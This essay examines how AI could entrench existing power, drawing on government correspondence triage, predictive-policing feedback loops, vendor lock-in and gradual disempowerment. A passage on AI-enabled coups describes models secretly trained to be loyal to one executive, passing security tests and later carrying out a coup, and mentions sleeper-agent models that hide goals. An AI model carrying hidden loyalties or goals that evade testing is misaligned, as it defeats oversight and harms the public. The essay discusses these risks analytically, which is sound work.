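# How AI could entrench existing power: control of attention, neglected problems and the argument for catastrophe

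## What it means for AI to entrench the status quo

AI systems can help people who already hold power keep it. Lawyers and political scientists have an older word for this, entrenchment. A government can use AI to watch its opponents, and a company can use it to fend off competitors. Neither use requires a coup or an AI system with aims of its own. AI governance researchers mostly discuss this possibility as part of a wider worry about concentrated power.

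Suppose a ministry that pays disability benefits hires a contractor to do the medical assessments. The contractor's new assessment form has a fault, and several thousand people lose payments they have a right to. When they write to complain, the ministry's AI system sorts their letters, but it has no category for faulty assessments, so it files most of them under "payment dates" and marks the angriest as needing no reply. Another AI tool drafts options for next year's contract from past policy papers, and every option keeps the contractor. The minister then gets a one-page AI summary of the week, in which complaints look normal and reply times have improved, and sincerely tells parliament that the service is working. Nobody lied or hid a document, but the claimants' complaints about the fault never reached anyone who could fix it.

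Every component of this ministry exists somewhere. The UK Foreign Office (FCDO) runs all mail to its main correspondence address through an AI tool, an average of 30,540 emails a month since March 2024, according to the FCDO's *Correspondence Triage* (2025), an official transparency record. One of the tool's models labels emails "No Response Required" if they contain offensive language or ask no policy question. It was right about 90% of the time in testing. If that rate held for the whole mailbox, it would mislabel some 3,000 emails a month, including both emails wrongly given the label and emails that should have received it. The Department for Education's *Correspondence Drafter* composes replies for staff to check. Japan's government plans to use AI to help draft answers to parliamentary questions, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Govt to Use AI to Help Draft Parliamentary Responses*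 (2026). AI already summarises British ministers' briefings, according to *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), a New Statesman investigation.

That is evidence that the parts exist, but not that they bury scandals. Foreign Office staff review every email after triage and can overrule the labels, and the tool is partly meant to flag high-risk messages sooner. Ministers also depended on filters long before AI. A former senior civil servant told Dunn that ministers in the 1990s were "prisoners of their officials", who held a monopoly on advice. A minister who can question a document directly might escape some of that. The Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence* takes this benefit seriously, but also warns that careless use can hide the trade-offs in a recommendation, because an AI draft may quietly favour some political principles over others and an official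 who doesn't probe it passes the bias on to the minister.

Sorting complaints can also expose a scandal. India's central complaints portal receives over 2.5 million complaints a year, and its new chatbot selects the ministry and category for each citizen (Business Standard, *Centre unveils AI-enabled chatbot to help citizens launch grievances online*, 2026). Jitendra Singh, the minister in charge, said that the same complaint arriving from different parts of the country "indicates a systemic flaw" (LatestLY, *Govt Develops AI-HI Hybrid Grievance Redressal Model to Boost Citizen Satisfaction*, 2026). A system set up to look for such repeats might well have caught the faulty form in the invented ministry. Whether sorting reveals such flaws depends largely on what the operators set the software to count and who sees the results.

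### The basic terms

The usual definition of power comes from the sociologist Max Weber. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) adapts it for AI, defining power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, even when others resist. An incumbent is a person, party, company or state that already holds power in the setting under discussion. In the ministry, the incumbents are the government and, to a lesser extent, the contractor. A check is anything that lets others limit or remove an incumbent, such as an election, a court, a strike, or an official who refuses an order.

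Concentration of power is a shift of power from many actors to few. Entrenchment means making a holder of power, or an arrangement, harder to remove or change. Either can happen without the other, though people often confuse them. A wartime cabinet may gather sweeping powers and then lose the next election, which is concentration without entrenchment. Two rival parties may also agree on electoral districts that keep all their sitting members safe. Neither party gains power relative to the other, but voters can no longer easily remove either.

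The district example comes from *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015), which points out that "harder to change" always needs a comparison and that lawyers use at least two. One compares the actual route to change with a route that tracks majority opinion better. The other compares how hard an arrangement is to undo with how hard it was to set up. The results can differ. An unpopular politician who cannot be dislodged, but who first had to beat a predecessor with the same advantages, is entrenched by the first comparison but not the second. For AI, the natural comparison is before and after, so AI has entrenched an incumbent if the incumbent is harder to remove once AI systems are in place than it was without them.

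Levinson and Sachs also show that incumbents can do this without changing the rules of elections or lawmaking. In 2011 Wisconsin's Republican legislature sharply cut the bargaining rights of public-sector unions, which mostly fund and organise Democratic campaigns, and exempted the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor. The law left voting rights and district boundaries unchanged but weakened organisations that the opposition relied on at elections. Levinson and Sachs call this functional entrenchment. They were not writing about AI, but most of the ways AI could protect an incumbent would be of this kind. The invented ministry, for example, changes which facts reach which officials without amending any statute.

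Lock-in is the most extreme form of entrenchment, in which an arrangement will very probably last for a very long time. Some writers use the word more loosely. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, applies it to any past choice that effectively rules out the alternatives, such as infrastructure that has become too costly to replace. How long AI could make an arrangement last is disputed.

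### When the actor already has the power

Stead and Hobbs define the worst outcome, extreme AI-driven power concentration, by three conditions. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire economic, political or military power, or power over what people believe. That actor or group must use the power to severely disempower a majority of people. The disempowerment must become structurally entrenched, so that it reinforces itself and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

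Each condition can arise in several ways. An actor might acquire power because it alone has the best AI models, or because it controls the hardware. In the first quarter of 2026 Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. An actor might also combine widely available AI with something others lack, such as a security service. People can be disempowered politically, through captured institutions and surveillance, or economically, as when they lose their labour income. They can also be disempowered by force, or by control over what they get to know. Entrenchment follows if rulers stop needing the generals and officials who could once have removed them, or if ordinary people's work loses the value that gave them leverage. A lead in AI may also make it easier to extend that lead,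 values built into AI systems may outlive the people who chose them, and a society may come to depend on systems it cannot switch off.

Most discussion starts with the acquisition of power, but an incumbent can skip most of that step. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, according to *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours. Their governments would need AI only to keep the power they already have, so they could meet the conditions on disempowerment and entrenchment with very little acquisition. This is an inference from the framework that Stead and Hobbs do not draw themselves, though one of their examples, a government that adds AI to its existing security apparatus to repress its citizens, comes close.

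Strictly speaking, the incumbent still gains some power. Power is the ability to get one's way against resistance, so anything that weakens the resistance increases the incumbent's power, even if its budget, staff and legal authority stay the same. The government in the ministry example gained nothing one could list, but it became a little more able to continue a failing policy over the objections of the people it hurt. This kind of entrenchment is hard to spot because people lose the ability to object slowly, usually without a clear date like that of a seizure of power.

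Stead and Hobbs reserve the word "extreme" for enduring and severe disempowerment of most people worldwide. Wrongly stopping a benefit for several thousand people falls far short of that. AI can entrench an incumbent in a single ministry, industry or town, but the claim that many such small cases could add up to something catastrophic needs a separate argument.

When AI entrenches the status quo, identifiable people still hold power, and they are the same people as before. Three related ideas are easy to confuse with this. In an AI-enabled coup, a person or small group uses AI to seize power they did not lawfully hold, usually fast. In an AI takeover, AI systems themselves take control from humans. In gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence without any seizure of power, as AI replaces their work in the economy, culture and the state. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues,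 2025), which introduced the term, contrasts it with the usual worry that power will gather in a small group of humans. In its scenario, a great deal of power may effectively pass to AI systems instead. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, describes the result as systemic drift, in which institutions slowly cease to serve human interests.

### Four hard cases

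A definition this broad will catch some things that nobody minds, so it helps to try it on awkward examples.

A constitution that protects free speech from a hostile majority is an obvious example of deliberate entrenchment, and most people are glad of it. Levinson and Sachs have a point when they object to the standard defence of constitutions, which is that they fix the rules of politics and leave open who wins. Constitutions also protect particular policies, and the American one once protected slavery, which took a civil war to remove. Constitutional protections for free speech and for slavery are both hard to repeal, but a right to free speech lets people challenge everything else in the system, including the constitution itself, while slavery took that ability away from the people it harmed.

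Suppose a party uses AI to shorten hospital queues and wins three elections in a row. On Levinson and Sachs's account this is not entrenchment, however long it lasts. They compare it with the law against homicide, which survives because people still want it. That seems right for the hospital case, but a scenario that Hadshar discusses in an 80,000 Hours interview is harder. Voters are growing rich and happily elect whoever offers the best material benefits, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone reads and believes. Levinson and Sachs would struggle to object, because they deliberately take voters' preferences as given, however those preferences came about. This simplification is sensible for election law but leaves out too much for AI, since shaping what people know and want is one of the main things an incumbent could use AI for. A better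 question is whether voters would find out if the party failed them, and whether they could then remove it. This makes the line blurrier, because every politician tries to influence what voters think.

A firm can dominate a market without being entrenched if a better product could displace it next year. *AI and the Economy* (2026) argues that AI strengthens incumbent firms and also creates openings for new ones, so concentration may rise in some sectors while new firms displace incumbents in others. A dominant firm starts to become entrenched when it can use its profits to protect its position. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI supply chains, draws on the economist Luigi Zingales to explain why firms that dominate a market can afford to seek political influence and have good reason to, since that influence helps them stay dominant. The study also finds that concentration rises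 upstream, from AI models towards the inputs they depend on. Nvidia's 83% share does not by itself show that Nvidia is entrenched. That also depends on how hard it is for a rival to enter the market and whether Nvidia can influence that.

The last case is a policy that hardly anyone likes but nobody repeals. If repeal is as easy as it ever was, the policy has merely persisted, not become entrenched. But such policies often gain defenders. The American tax deduction for mortgage interest created, apparently by accident, a bloc of homeowners and lenders who now defend it. When Congress exempted existing coal plants from strict pollution limits in 1970, it created an interest group that obstructed later climate measures. Levinson and Sachs see no reason why intention should matter here, since people living under a past decision face the same constraint whether or not anybody planned it. This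 matters for AI, where much of the entrenchment may be unplanned.

### What makes entrenchment objectionable

Levinson and Sachs doubt that entrenchment has clear boundaries. Every war, loan or new school limits what later governments can do, and if all of that counts as entrenchment, the term no longer distinguishes anything. Their doubt is fair about classifying entrenchment, but it matters less for deciding when to object to it.

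In the bad cases, people have lost the ability to contest an arrangement or to reverse it. If stability itself were the problem, the free speech clause and the well-run hospitals would be as bad as slavery. AI can damage one of these abilities without affecting the other. In the ministry, the minister could have ended the contract with a signature, but nobody managed to contest it because the objection never arrived. A firm that controls an essential input may create the opposite problem, where everybody knows about the arrangement and newspapers complain weekly, but no customer can leave.

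*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies a similar standard to catastrophe. It argues that concentrated power alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts either must explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. It also argues that spreading power widely is not automatically safe. The technology may also be working exactly as its operators intend.

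By that standard, the ministry is a mild case if it is the only institution using such software. A claimant can still go to a newspaper, a court or a member of parliament, and one persistent journalist could quickly undo the entrenchment. The case is worse if the newspaper ranks its tips with similar software and the member of parliament's office sorts its post the same way.

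## AI systems that repeat past decisions and become hard to replace

The contract in the invented ministry stayed in place because the mail software lacked a category and the drafting tool worked from old papers. Nobody there set out to protect the contractor. Unintended entrenchment of this kind is older than AI, and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum gave an early account of it in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976).

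Weizenbaum argued that American institutions struggled with growth and complexity in the decades after the Second World War, which might have forced political change, but that the computer arrived "just in time" and the old structures survived almost intact. *Computers as conservative technologies* (Stalder, 1999) quotes the passage at length. Weizenbaum had helped design a computer system for the Bank of America. In *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (ben-Aaron, 1985), he said that banks expected far more cheques than they could process and might have had to decentralise or reorganise by region if computers had not let them stay as they were. Weizenbaum's book makes the same argument about welfare. Computers let the government keep running the existing system centrally, when an unmanageable workload might have led someone to propose a simpler one, such as a negative income tax,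 which pays people on low incomes through the tax system.

This argument depends on what would have happened without computers, which nobody can observe. A bank with too many cheques could have regionalised, but it could also have hired more clerks or charged for each cheque. The historian Sarasin (2022), rereading Weizenbaum's book some forty years later, found it sweeping and contradictory. But Weizenbaum did have one good piece of evidence, which *computer power conserves power* (2021), a blog post on the book, highlights. He described managers who studied their firms' operations to decide what a new computer should do. They often found large improvements that required no computer, then often bought one anyway for fashion or prestige. So alternatives existed in at least some firms, but it is unclear whether more pressure would have made managers adopt them.

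The argument applies to AI with little change. An office that can't read all its mail has a reason to ask why so many people are writing, and perhaps to simplify a form. Software that clears the backlog removes that reason, even if it sorts every letter correctly.

### Decisions that produce their own evidence

Weizenbaum's computers helped institutions keep up with their workload. Software that learns from records can also keep an old pattern of decisions going. An organisation trains a system on its past decisions and uses it to direct new ones, such as where to send staff. The staff record only what they find in those places, and their records train the next version. Lenders have the same problem, since a bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

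Researchers have studied this loop most closely in policing. Police in the US and UK have used software to predict where crime will happen, and *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists feedback loops among the risks. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues proved how such a loop arises, using a model small enough to work through by hand.

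Suppose one officer patrols two districts, North and South. Crime is equally common in both, and the officer has a 10% chance of coming across an offence on any visit. Past patrols went to North twice as often, so the records list 20 offences there and 10 in South. Each morning the software picks a district at random, weighted by recorded offences, so North has a two-thirds chance of being chosen. Over the next 300 days, the officer can expect to visit North 200 times and South 100 times, and to record 20 new offences in North and 10 in South. With totals of 40 and 20, North would still look twice as dangerous, and a manager who checked the forecasts against the new records would find them accurate.

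More data does not fix this. The split of patrols shifts by chance in the early days and then settles, and Ensign and colleagues show that the odds of where it settles depend only on the starting records. North's long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting counts. With counts of 20 and 10, that share averages two-thirds and has only about a 3% chance of being half or less. An officer who chose between the districts by tossing a fair coin every morning would eventually have found that they were the same.

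The result is more extreme if crime differs slightly between the districts. If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other, the model eventually sends nearly every patrol to the second.

Real systems usually also count crimes that residents report, which reach the police whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues stress that these reports weaken the loop without removing it, but their own formula suggests they can weaken it a lot. If reports make up half the weight in the data, the 11% district gets about 54% of patrols, compared with a fair share of 52%. If they make up a tenth, it gets 62%. In the example with equal crime, any steady flow of reports eventually returns the split to half and half, as long as residents of both districts report at the same rate.

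*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, in which predictive policing software predicted fewer hotspots in districts where victims report less, whatever the true crime rate. Relying on victims' reports can therefore replace the bias caused by where police have been with one caused by differences in who calls them.

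It's less clear how much of this is due to AI. Semsar and colleagues simulated policing in Baltimore and compared predictive software with the older practice of sending officers to places where simple statistics show a cluster of crime. The older practice also created a feedback loop. Over 300 simulated days, the predictive software was more accurate and, on average, fairer, but its bias grew faster, so it might become the less fair method over a longer run. In some runs the software sent too many officers to White neighbourhoods, the opposite of what earlier studies had found. Semsar and colleagues also discuss a randomised trial that found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when an algorithm chose the hotspots and days when human analysts did, but the trial didn't track the feedback loop over long-term use. On this evidence, the loop is real and predates AI, and software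 may mainly change its speed.

The loop does make an arrangement harder to contest. Residents of South who think the police neglect them need records from South to prove it, but patrols collect few there. The ministry's drafting tool could have the same effect. It learns from past policy papers that recommend keeping the contractor, so its drafts recommend the same, and the next year those drafts are among the papers it learns from.

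### Whether opinions can get stuck too

Language models learn from what people write, people adopt some of what the models tell them, and the next models learn from what those people write. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this loop could lock a whole population into false beliefs.

In one mathematical model, an AI and a group of people all try to estimate the same unknown number. Each person takes private measurements, which are noisy but right on average, and also hears the AI's estimate, which is based on everybody's current beliefs. People treat that estimate as independent evidence even though it already reflects their own beliefs, so they count their own evidence twice and become overconfident. The AI then learns from these overconfident beliefs, and its next estimate passes them back to the group.

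The outcome depends on how much the people and the AI trust each other. Let N be the number of people plus the AI, λ₁ the weight the AI gives each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI's. If (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ is 1 or less, everyone reaches the truth with probability 1. If it is more than 1, that probability is zero, and the group grows ever more certain of a wrong number. With 100 people, the product exceeds 1 when both weights are slightly above 0.1.

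The group may get stuck less easily than this suggests, because Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people tend to give each member of a group less weight as the group grows. If the AI gives the whole crowd only as much weight as a single adviser, λ₁ shrinks to 1/(N − 1), and the group gets stuck only if people trust the AI more than they trust themselves. The outcome therefore depends on how much weight real training gives to users, which Qiu and colleagues do not measure.

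They also ran simulations in which a hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, took on opinions from a Reddit debating forum. In each round, another copy playing an expert authority summed up the group's views, and the hundred then revised their own. On all four topics, the group ended up near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. One topic was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the US Supreme Court justice, failed her own ideals by not stepping down. Opinion started at about 0.5 and finished around 0.9 after 200 rounds. The loop therefore locked the group into a different opinion from the one it started with. The researchers had also told the copies how much to trust the authority, and gave them no new evidence that might have moved them back.

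The real-world data are more ambiguous. Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year, and measured how varied the moral, political and religious ideas in users' own messages were. Variety fell over time in messages to GPT-4 and rose in messages to GPT-3.5. They then looked at the dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates for which they had data. Among the most active 1% of users, variety fell after updates on all six measures, though only two of the falls were statistically significant.

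Qiu and colleagues write that they aren't certain why the drops happen, and they call for randomised experiments. The models were several generations old by 2026. People's messages might have become less varied only because they had learned what the tool was good for. The paper gives a reason to run the experiments, but it is weak evidence of lock-in and even weaker evidence of anything that keeps a particular incumbent in place.

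### Why customers stop checking

An institution can also become unable to do without a system. Weizenbaum argues in his book that business and government didn't need the computer to survive after the war, but adopted it so eagerly that it soon became essential. Part of this is what economists call switching costs, meaning what a customer loses by changing supplier. An organisation that adopts an AI model builds its daily work around it, stores prompts that suit the model, tunes it on the organisation's data and connects other software to it. Much of that work loses its value if the organisation switches to another supplier.

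Staff also forget how to do the work. Hartzog and Silbey (2026) point out in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that employees pass know-how on to their successors, and that this stops when software takes over the job instead. The remaining staff get less practice. Direct evidence for this is still thin. In one survey that Hartzog and Silbey cite, office workers reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used generative AI, but such self-reports are hard to interpret. Still, it seems clear enough that losing these skills would weaken the ministry's bargaining position. If the ministry has let go of everyone who could sort the letters by hand, the vendor has little reason to believe a threat to switch the software off.

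*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models how the cost of switching away from an AI system affects what its vendor spends on preventing harm. In the model, an organisation demands a minimum level of openness to inspection before it buys. The vendor chooses how open to be and how much to spend on preventing harm, and the organisation then chooses how closely to monitor the system. Monitoring costs money, so it is worthwhile only if evidence of a fault gets the organisation something in return, such as compensation. The model divides the value of that recourse by 1 + s, where s is the switching cost. As s rises, the organisation monitors less and is less likely to find faults, so the vendor expects fewer penalties and spends less on preventing harm. The vendor is also only as open as the organisation requires. Burnat and Davidson call this proxy compliance,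 because the vendor meets the visible requirements but does less to prevent harm than would be best for society.

In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the system has a 60% chance of causing harm if the vendor does nothing about it. With s at 9 and no independent audits, the chance is 37%. Making switching easier by lowering s to 1 reduces it to 27%. Strong independent audits bring it to zero whether s is 1 or 9, so in this example audits matter much more than easier switching. Raising the buyer's minimum to full openness also brings the chance to zero, provided the vendor still wants the contract. That suggests a buyer should negotiate hard before signing, while it can still walk away. The numbers are illustrative, and Burnat and Davidson leave testing the mechanism on real contracts to later work.

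In the model, an arrangement that is hard to reverse also becomes harder to contest. An official who can't afford to leave a vendor still has the right to complain, but has less reason to look for problems.

### Who controls the connections

A supplier can also make itself hard to replace by controlling the interface, the technical rules through which other software connects to its product. *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026) traces how this happened to four older kinds of software that promised to act for their users, including ad blockers and spam filters.

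In 2019 Google announced a new interface for extensions to its Chrome browser. The old one let an ad blocker inspect each request a web page made and cancel it immediately. With the new one, the blocker gives Chrome a list of rules in advance, Chrome applies them, and Google limits the number of rules. Google didn't ban ad blockers, and it cited security and speed as reasons for the change. There was some evidence for the speed argument, since about 90% of the blocking rules in the most popular filter list went unused in typical browsing. Developers still disagree about how much the change weakened ad blockers. Firefox kept the old interface, so people can still use the full version of blockers such as uBlock Origin by switching browsers.

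Google also sells more of the advertising at issue than anyone else, so this entrenchment may have been deliberate. Gamba and colleagues are more interested in how the argument over ad blocking changed. People used to fight in public over which ads a browser should block, and anyone who disliked a filter list could copy it and change it. The interface moved much of that decision inside one company. Spam filtering went further in the same direction. Inboxes improved a great deal, but users lost any organised way to challenge how the filters worked, a loss they couldn't see by comparing their inboxes before and after. This happened partly because a closed industry forum set the standards.

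Gamba and colleagues see the same pattern beginning with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as shopping or booking for a user. Many agents connect to other services through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that the AI company Anthropic released in late 2024 and later donated to an industry foundation. Platform providers sit on the foundation's governing board, where user organisations have no formal place. But the rules are new, and Gamba and colleagues think outsiders can still change them.

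### The case for creative destruction

New technology also ruins dominant firms, which is a serious reason to doubt that AI will protect them. The economist Joseph Schumpeter called this process creative destruction, and *AI and the Economy* treats AI as its latest wave. The essay also explains that large firms may gain anyway, because a model costs a great deal to develop and very little to copy, and it often improves as more people use it.

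The figures available in 2026 offer some support to both sides. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which sums the squares of firms' percentage market shares and reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. *Artificial Intelligence* puts the use of leading AI models at about 1,150, equivalent to roughly nine equal-sized firms, and cloud computing at 1,410. Both are below 1,800, the level above which US agencies call a market highly concentrated. Assembling advanced chips into finished packages scores 8,100, and the machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000 because a single company makes them. Firms that build models therefore face plenty of competition, but they all depend on the same few suppliers.

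Economists also disagree about the American economy as a whole. Among the studies that *Artificial Intelligence* reviews, De Loecker and colleagues estimate that the average markup over marginal cost rose from 21% in 1980 to 61%. Grullon and colleagues find that more than three-quarters of industries became more concentrated after the late 1990s. Benkard and colleagues, who defined markets narrowly, around particular products, find that concentration in the typical market fell between 1994 and 2019. Little of this evidence is recent enough to reflect generative AI. Entrenchment depends on whether the same firms lead their markets from one decade to the next, which a concentration index doesn't show.

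Even when a newcomer wins, the existing power structure may survive. In 1999, when Amazon was still the challenger, Stalder asked whether it was really so different from Walmart. Amazon is now one of the largest companies in the world. Its rise was creative destruction for the shops it put out of business, but its suppliers still have to deal with a giant company.

Von Thun argues in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* that people can easily swap one chatbot for another but will find it harder to leave an agent that knows their preferences and works through their bank account, calendar and email. Google, Meta and Microsoft are also bundling agents with products that people already use. Von Thun favours stronger competition policy but describes the market for agents as competitive for now. But agents might also make switching easier. Gamba and colleagues wonder whether an ordinary user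 could tell an agent to build a personal version of the browser that Chrome is built on, one that blocks ads the way Firefox allows, though they expect platforms may try to stop this.

Creative destruction is much less help with the benefits ministry, because it requires a rival that customers can switch to, and nobody can set up a competing ministry.

### Institutions that keep only their name

Law professors Hartzog and Silbey object that AI will destroy, rather than preserve, institutions such as courts, universities and the press, even when everyone uses it as intended. In addition to their point about lost expertise, they argue that AI removes the moments when people inside an institution debate a rule and sometimes change it. If an insurer's software decides which medical bills to pay, the patient may learn only that care now costs more, without hearing a reason they could dispute.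 Software also has no standing to object to a rule, whereas an employee who objects may get a hearing because doing so puts their job at risk.

Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University's law school, replied to Hartzog and Silbey by asking what they were comparing AI with. He objected that they describe institutions as they ought to work, while someone who can't afford a lawyer is choosing between imperfect AI help and no help at all. Paul Horwitz describes the exchange in a 2026 review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. He finds Perlman's objection somewhat beside the point, but adds that commitment to institutions had been weakening long before AI, which he likens to an accelerant poured on a house already on fire. Hartzog and Silbey's forecast that nearly all institutions will lose their function goes well beyond the evidence they offer, and is less convincing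 than their description of how this could happen to an institution.

Suppose the ministry has an appeals office that still accepts appeals and sends out decisions, but software writes the decisions and nobody left on the staff could assess a claim. The office has kept its name, its budget and its legal powers. The status quo is now safer for the minister and the contractor, because the office no longer overrules them, but it has gone for claimants, who used to be able to win. Whether AI has "preserved the institution" is therefore a poor question, because an appeals office is a check on power, and the people it used to restrain become more entrenched when it stops working.

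This makes Hartzog and Silbey easier to reconcile with Weizenbaum. They predict that institutions will become "ossified and delegitimized", and an ossified institution is roughly what Weizenbaum described. The two accounts differ over how long such an institution can last. Weizenbaum thought the computer had protected institutions from change at least for a time. Hartzog and Silbey think an institution won't survive if it can't adapt and people no longer believe in it. If they are right, the hollow appeals office protects the minister only while claimants keep sending it their appeals, which could be a long time. The Supreme Soviet, the Soviet Union's parliament, approved nearly everything the Communist Party leadership put to it for about fifty years.

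## Whether AI frees rulers from needing people's cooperation

The Supreme Soviet voted as the Soviet leadership wanted, but the leadership also needed soldiers to obey. In August 1991, Communist hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. The KGB's special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, where the resistance had gathered, and the coup collapsed within three days. A common worry is that AI could do the work of the soldiers, officials and workers whom rulers need.

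The argument goes like this:

1. Rulers need many other people: soldiers and police to enforce orders, officials to carry them out, and workers whose output and taxes pay for everything.
2. These people can refuse, strike, resign or talk to a newspaper, which limits what rulers can do.
3. AI systems can do a growing share of their work.
4. Rulers can obtain AI systems that do as they are told.
5. So other people will limit rulers less once rulers adopt AI.

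The argument fails without the claim about obedience, because an AI system that refused orders would limit a ruler much as a soldier who refused them would. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in an essay that autocrats need humans to carry out their orders, and that humans often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. The China scholar Rory Truex quotes the essay in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*

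### Coups, drift and the comparison with oil

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar apply this argument to seizures of power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Someone planning a coup today has to recruit supporters, and any of them may refuse or inform the authorities. A head of state with robot soldiers that put presidential orders first would need far fewer supporters. A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening, so the robots wouldn't have to make up the whole army.

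The loyalty of such robots might be written openly into their specifications or kept secret. In one of the report's scenarios, the chief executive of a leading AI company replaces the staff with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the executive. Each generation then builds the same loyalty into the next. Eventually the models help design military systems, which pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. Researchers have already built small demonstration models, called sleeper agents, that hide a goal until they can act on it. But these are far simpler than a secret loyalty that survives several generations of training and an army's own testing.

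The scenarios assume AI that outperforms top human experts in fields such as weapons design and persuasion, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Forethought cites a rough 2025 estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. On those figures, how soon robots replace soldiers depends more on the robots' skill than on their cost.

In gradual disempowerment, people lose power without anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues observe that American workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Firms and states have had to serve people because people do most of the producing and buying. If AI does the producing, firms that keep human staff will lose out to those that don't, and strikes will no longer stop production. A state funded mainly by taxes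 on AI profits will also have little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, develop that last point. The title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of states rich in oil or minerals to neglect their citizens because their revenue comes from those resources rather than from the citizens. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that states and companies would face the same temptation if their revenue came from AI. Education and welfare would no longer pay for themselves, so states and companies would stop investing in them. An earlier essay that is now part of the series, *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, argues that labour-replacing AI would make existing powers "more effective and entrenched".

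The comparison with oil also suggests an objection, because Norway became rich from oil without neglecting its people. The usual explanation is that it was already a well-run democracy. Disability claimants, like those in the invented ministry, are another example. Most pay little income tax, so a state that cared only about revenue would have cut them off long ago. They get their money partly because they can vote and sue, and because healthy voters know they might fall ill themselves.

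Kulveit and colleagues reply that votes and lawsuits would also lose their force once people had no economic power to back them. They admit that this backing is hard to recognise, since no society has ever been without it. Oil states come closest to doing without it, but they still employ soldiers and clerks. So it is unclear whether a democracy's institutions would keep working if the government no longer needed its people's work. Oil-rich Norway is some reason to think that they would for a while.

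### An incumbent who breaks no law

The argument also applies to incumbents who would never attempt a coup. Forethought's report describes a popular president who deploys AI throughout the executive branch and demands that it put presidential directives first, with only minimal checks that they are legal. Newspapers object and officials resign, but the courts, under pressure, allow the deployment. By the end, the president has not broken the law, and the people who might have refused an order are no longer in government.

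A less visible version needs no pressure on the courts, because office-holders already decide whom to hire and what software to buy. Suppose the benefits minister wants to apply a rule so strictly that many valid claims fail, which is legal but would look terrible in a newspaper. The job takes 20 officials, and each has a 5% chance of refusing or telling a journalist. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 comply and keep quiet is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If software takes over the work of 15 of them, the chance that the remaining five all do so is about 77%.

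These numbers are invented, and real officials don't decide independently, since one resignation can encourage others. Software may also replace the clerks who were least likely to object. The five who remain might be harder to replace, which would make a threat to resign more serious. Still, the example suggests that a ruler could gain a lot from automating only part of a workforce. This requires no conspiracy, because the minister can leave posts empty when people retire.

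Officials also limit a minister in a more ordinary way, by noticing problems and mentioning them. A clerk who had opened forty letters about the same faulty form would probably have told somebody. When the ministry replaced that clerk with the mail software, the minister became a little safer without intending to silence anyone.

### What facial recognition did in Chinese cities

The best evidence on whether AI helps a government control its people comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) used news reports to identify 9,267 protests, public demands and political threats between 2014 and 2020. It combined these with almost three million government purchasing contracts, including 28,023 that public security bodies signed with facial recognition companies.

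They first asked whether unrest leads the police to buy more facial recognition. They compared each prefecture, an administrative area usually centred on a city, with itself over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had barely risen before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

Something else, such as a local boom, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the team used the weather to isolate the effect of unrest. On days when there was unrest somewhere in China, conditions such as thunder and rain helped predict which other places would have it too, and thunder is unlikely to affect police software purchases in any other way. Unrest predicted from the weather raised purchases by more, about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

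It was harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because police buy the most AI where they expect unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore tested whether weather that tends to bring unrest brought less of it where police had already bought more AI. One extra standard deviation of AI reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter, or by at least half when cameras came with it. Cameras alone made no measurable difference. Neither did AI bought by schools, hospitals and banks, which suggests that the result doesn't just reflect a modern local government. The estimate is fairly rough, however, and with the fewest controls it is significant only at the 10% level.

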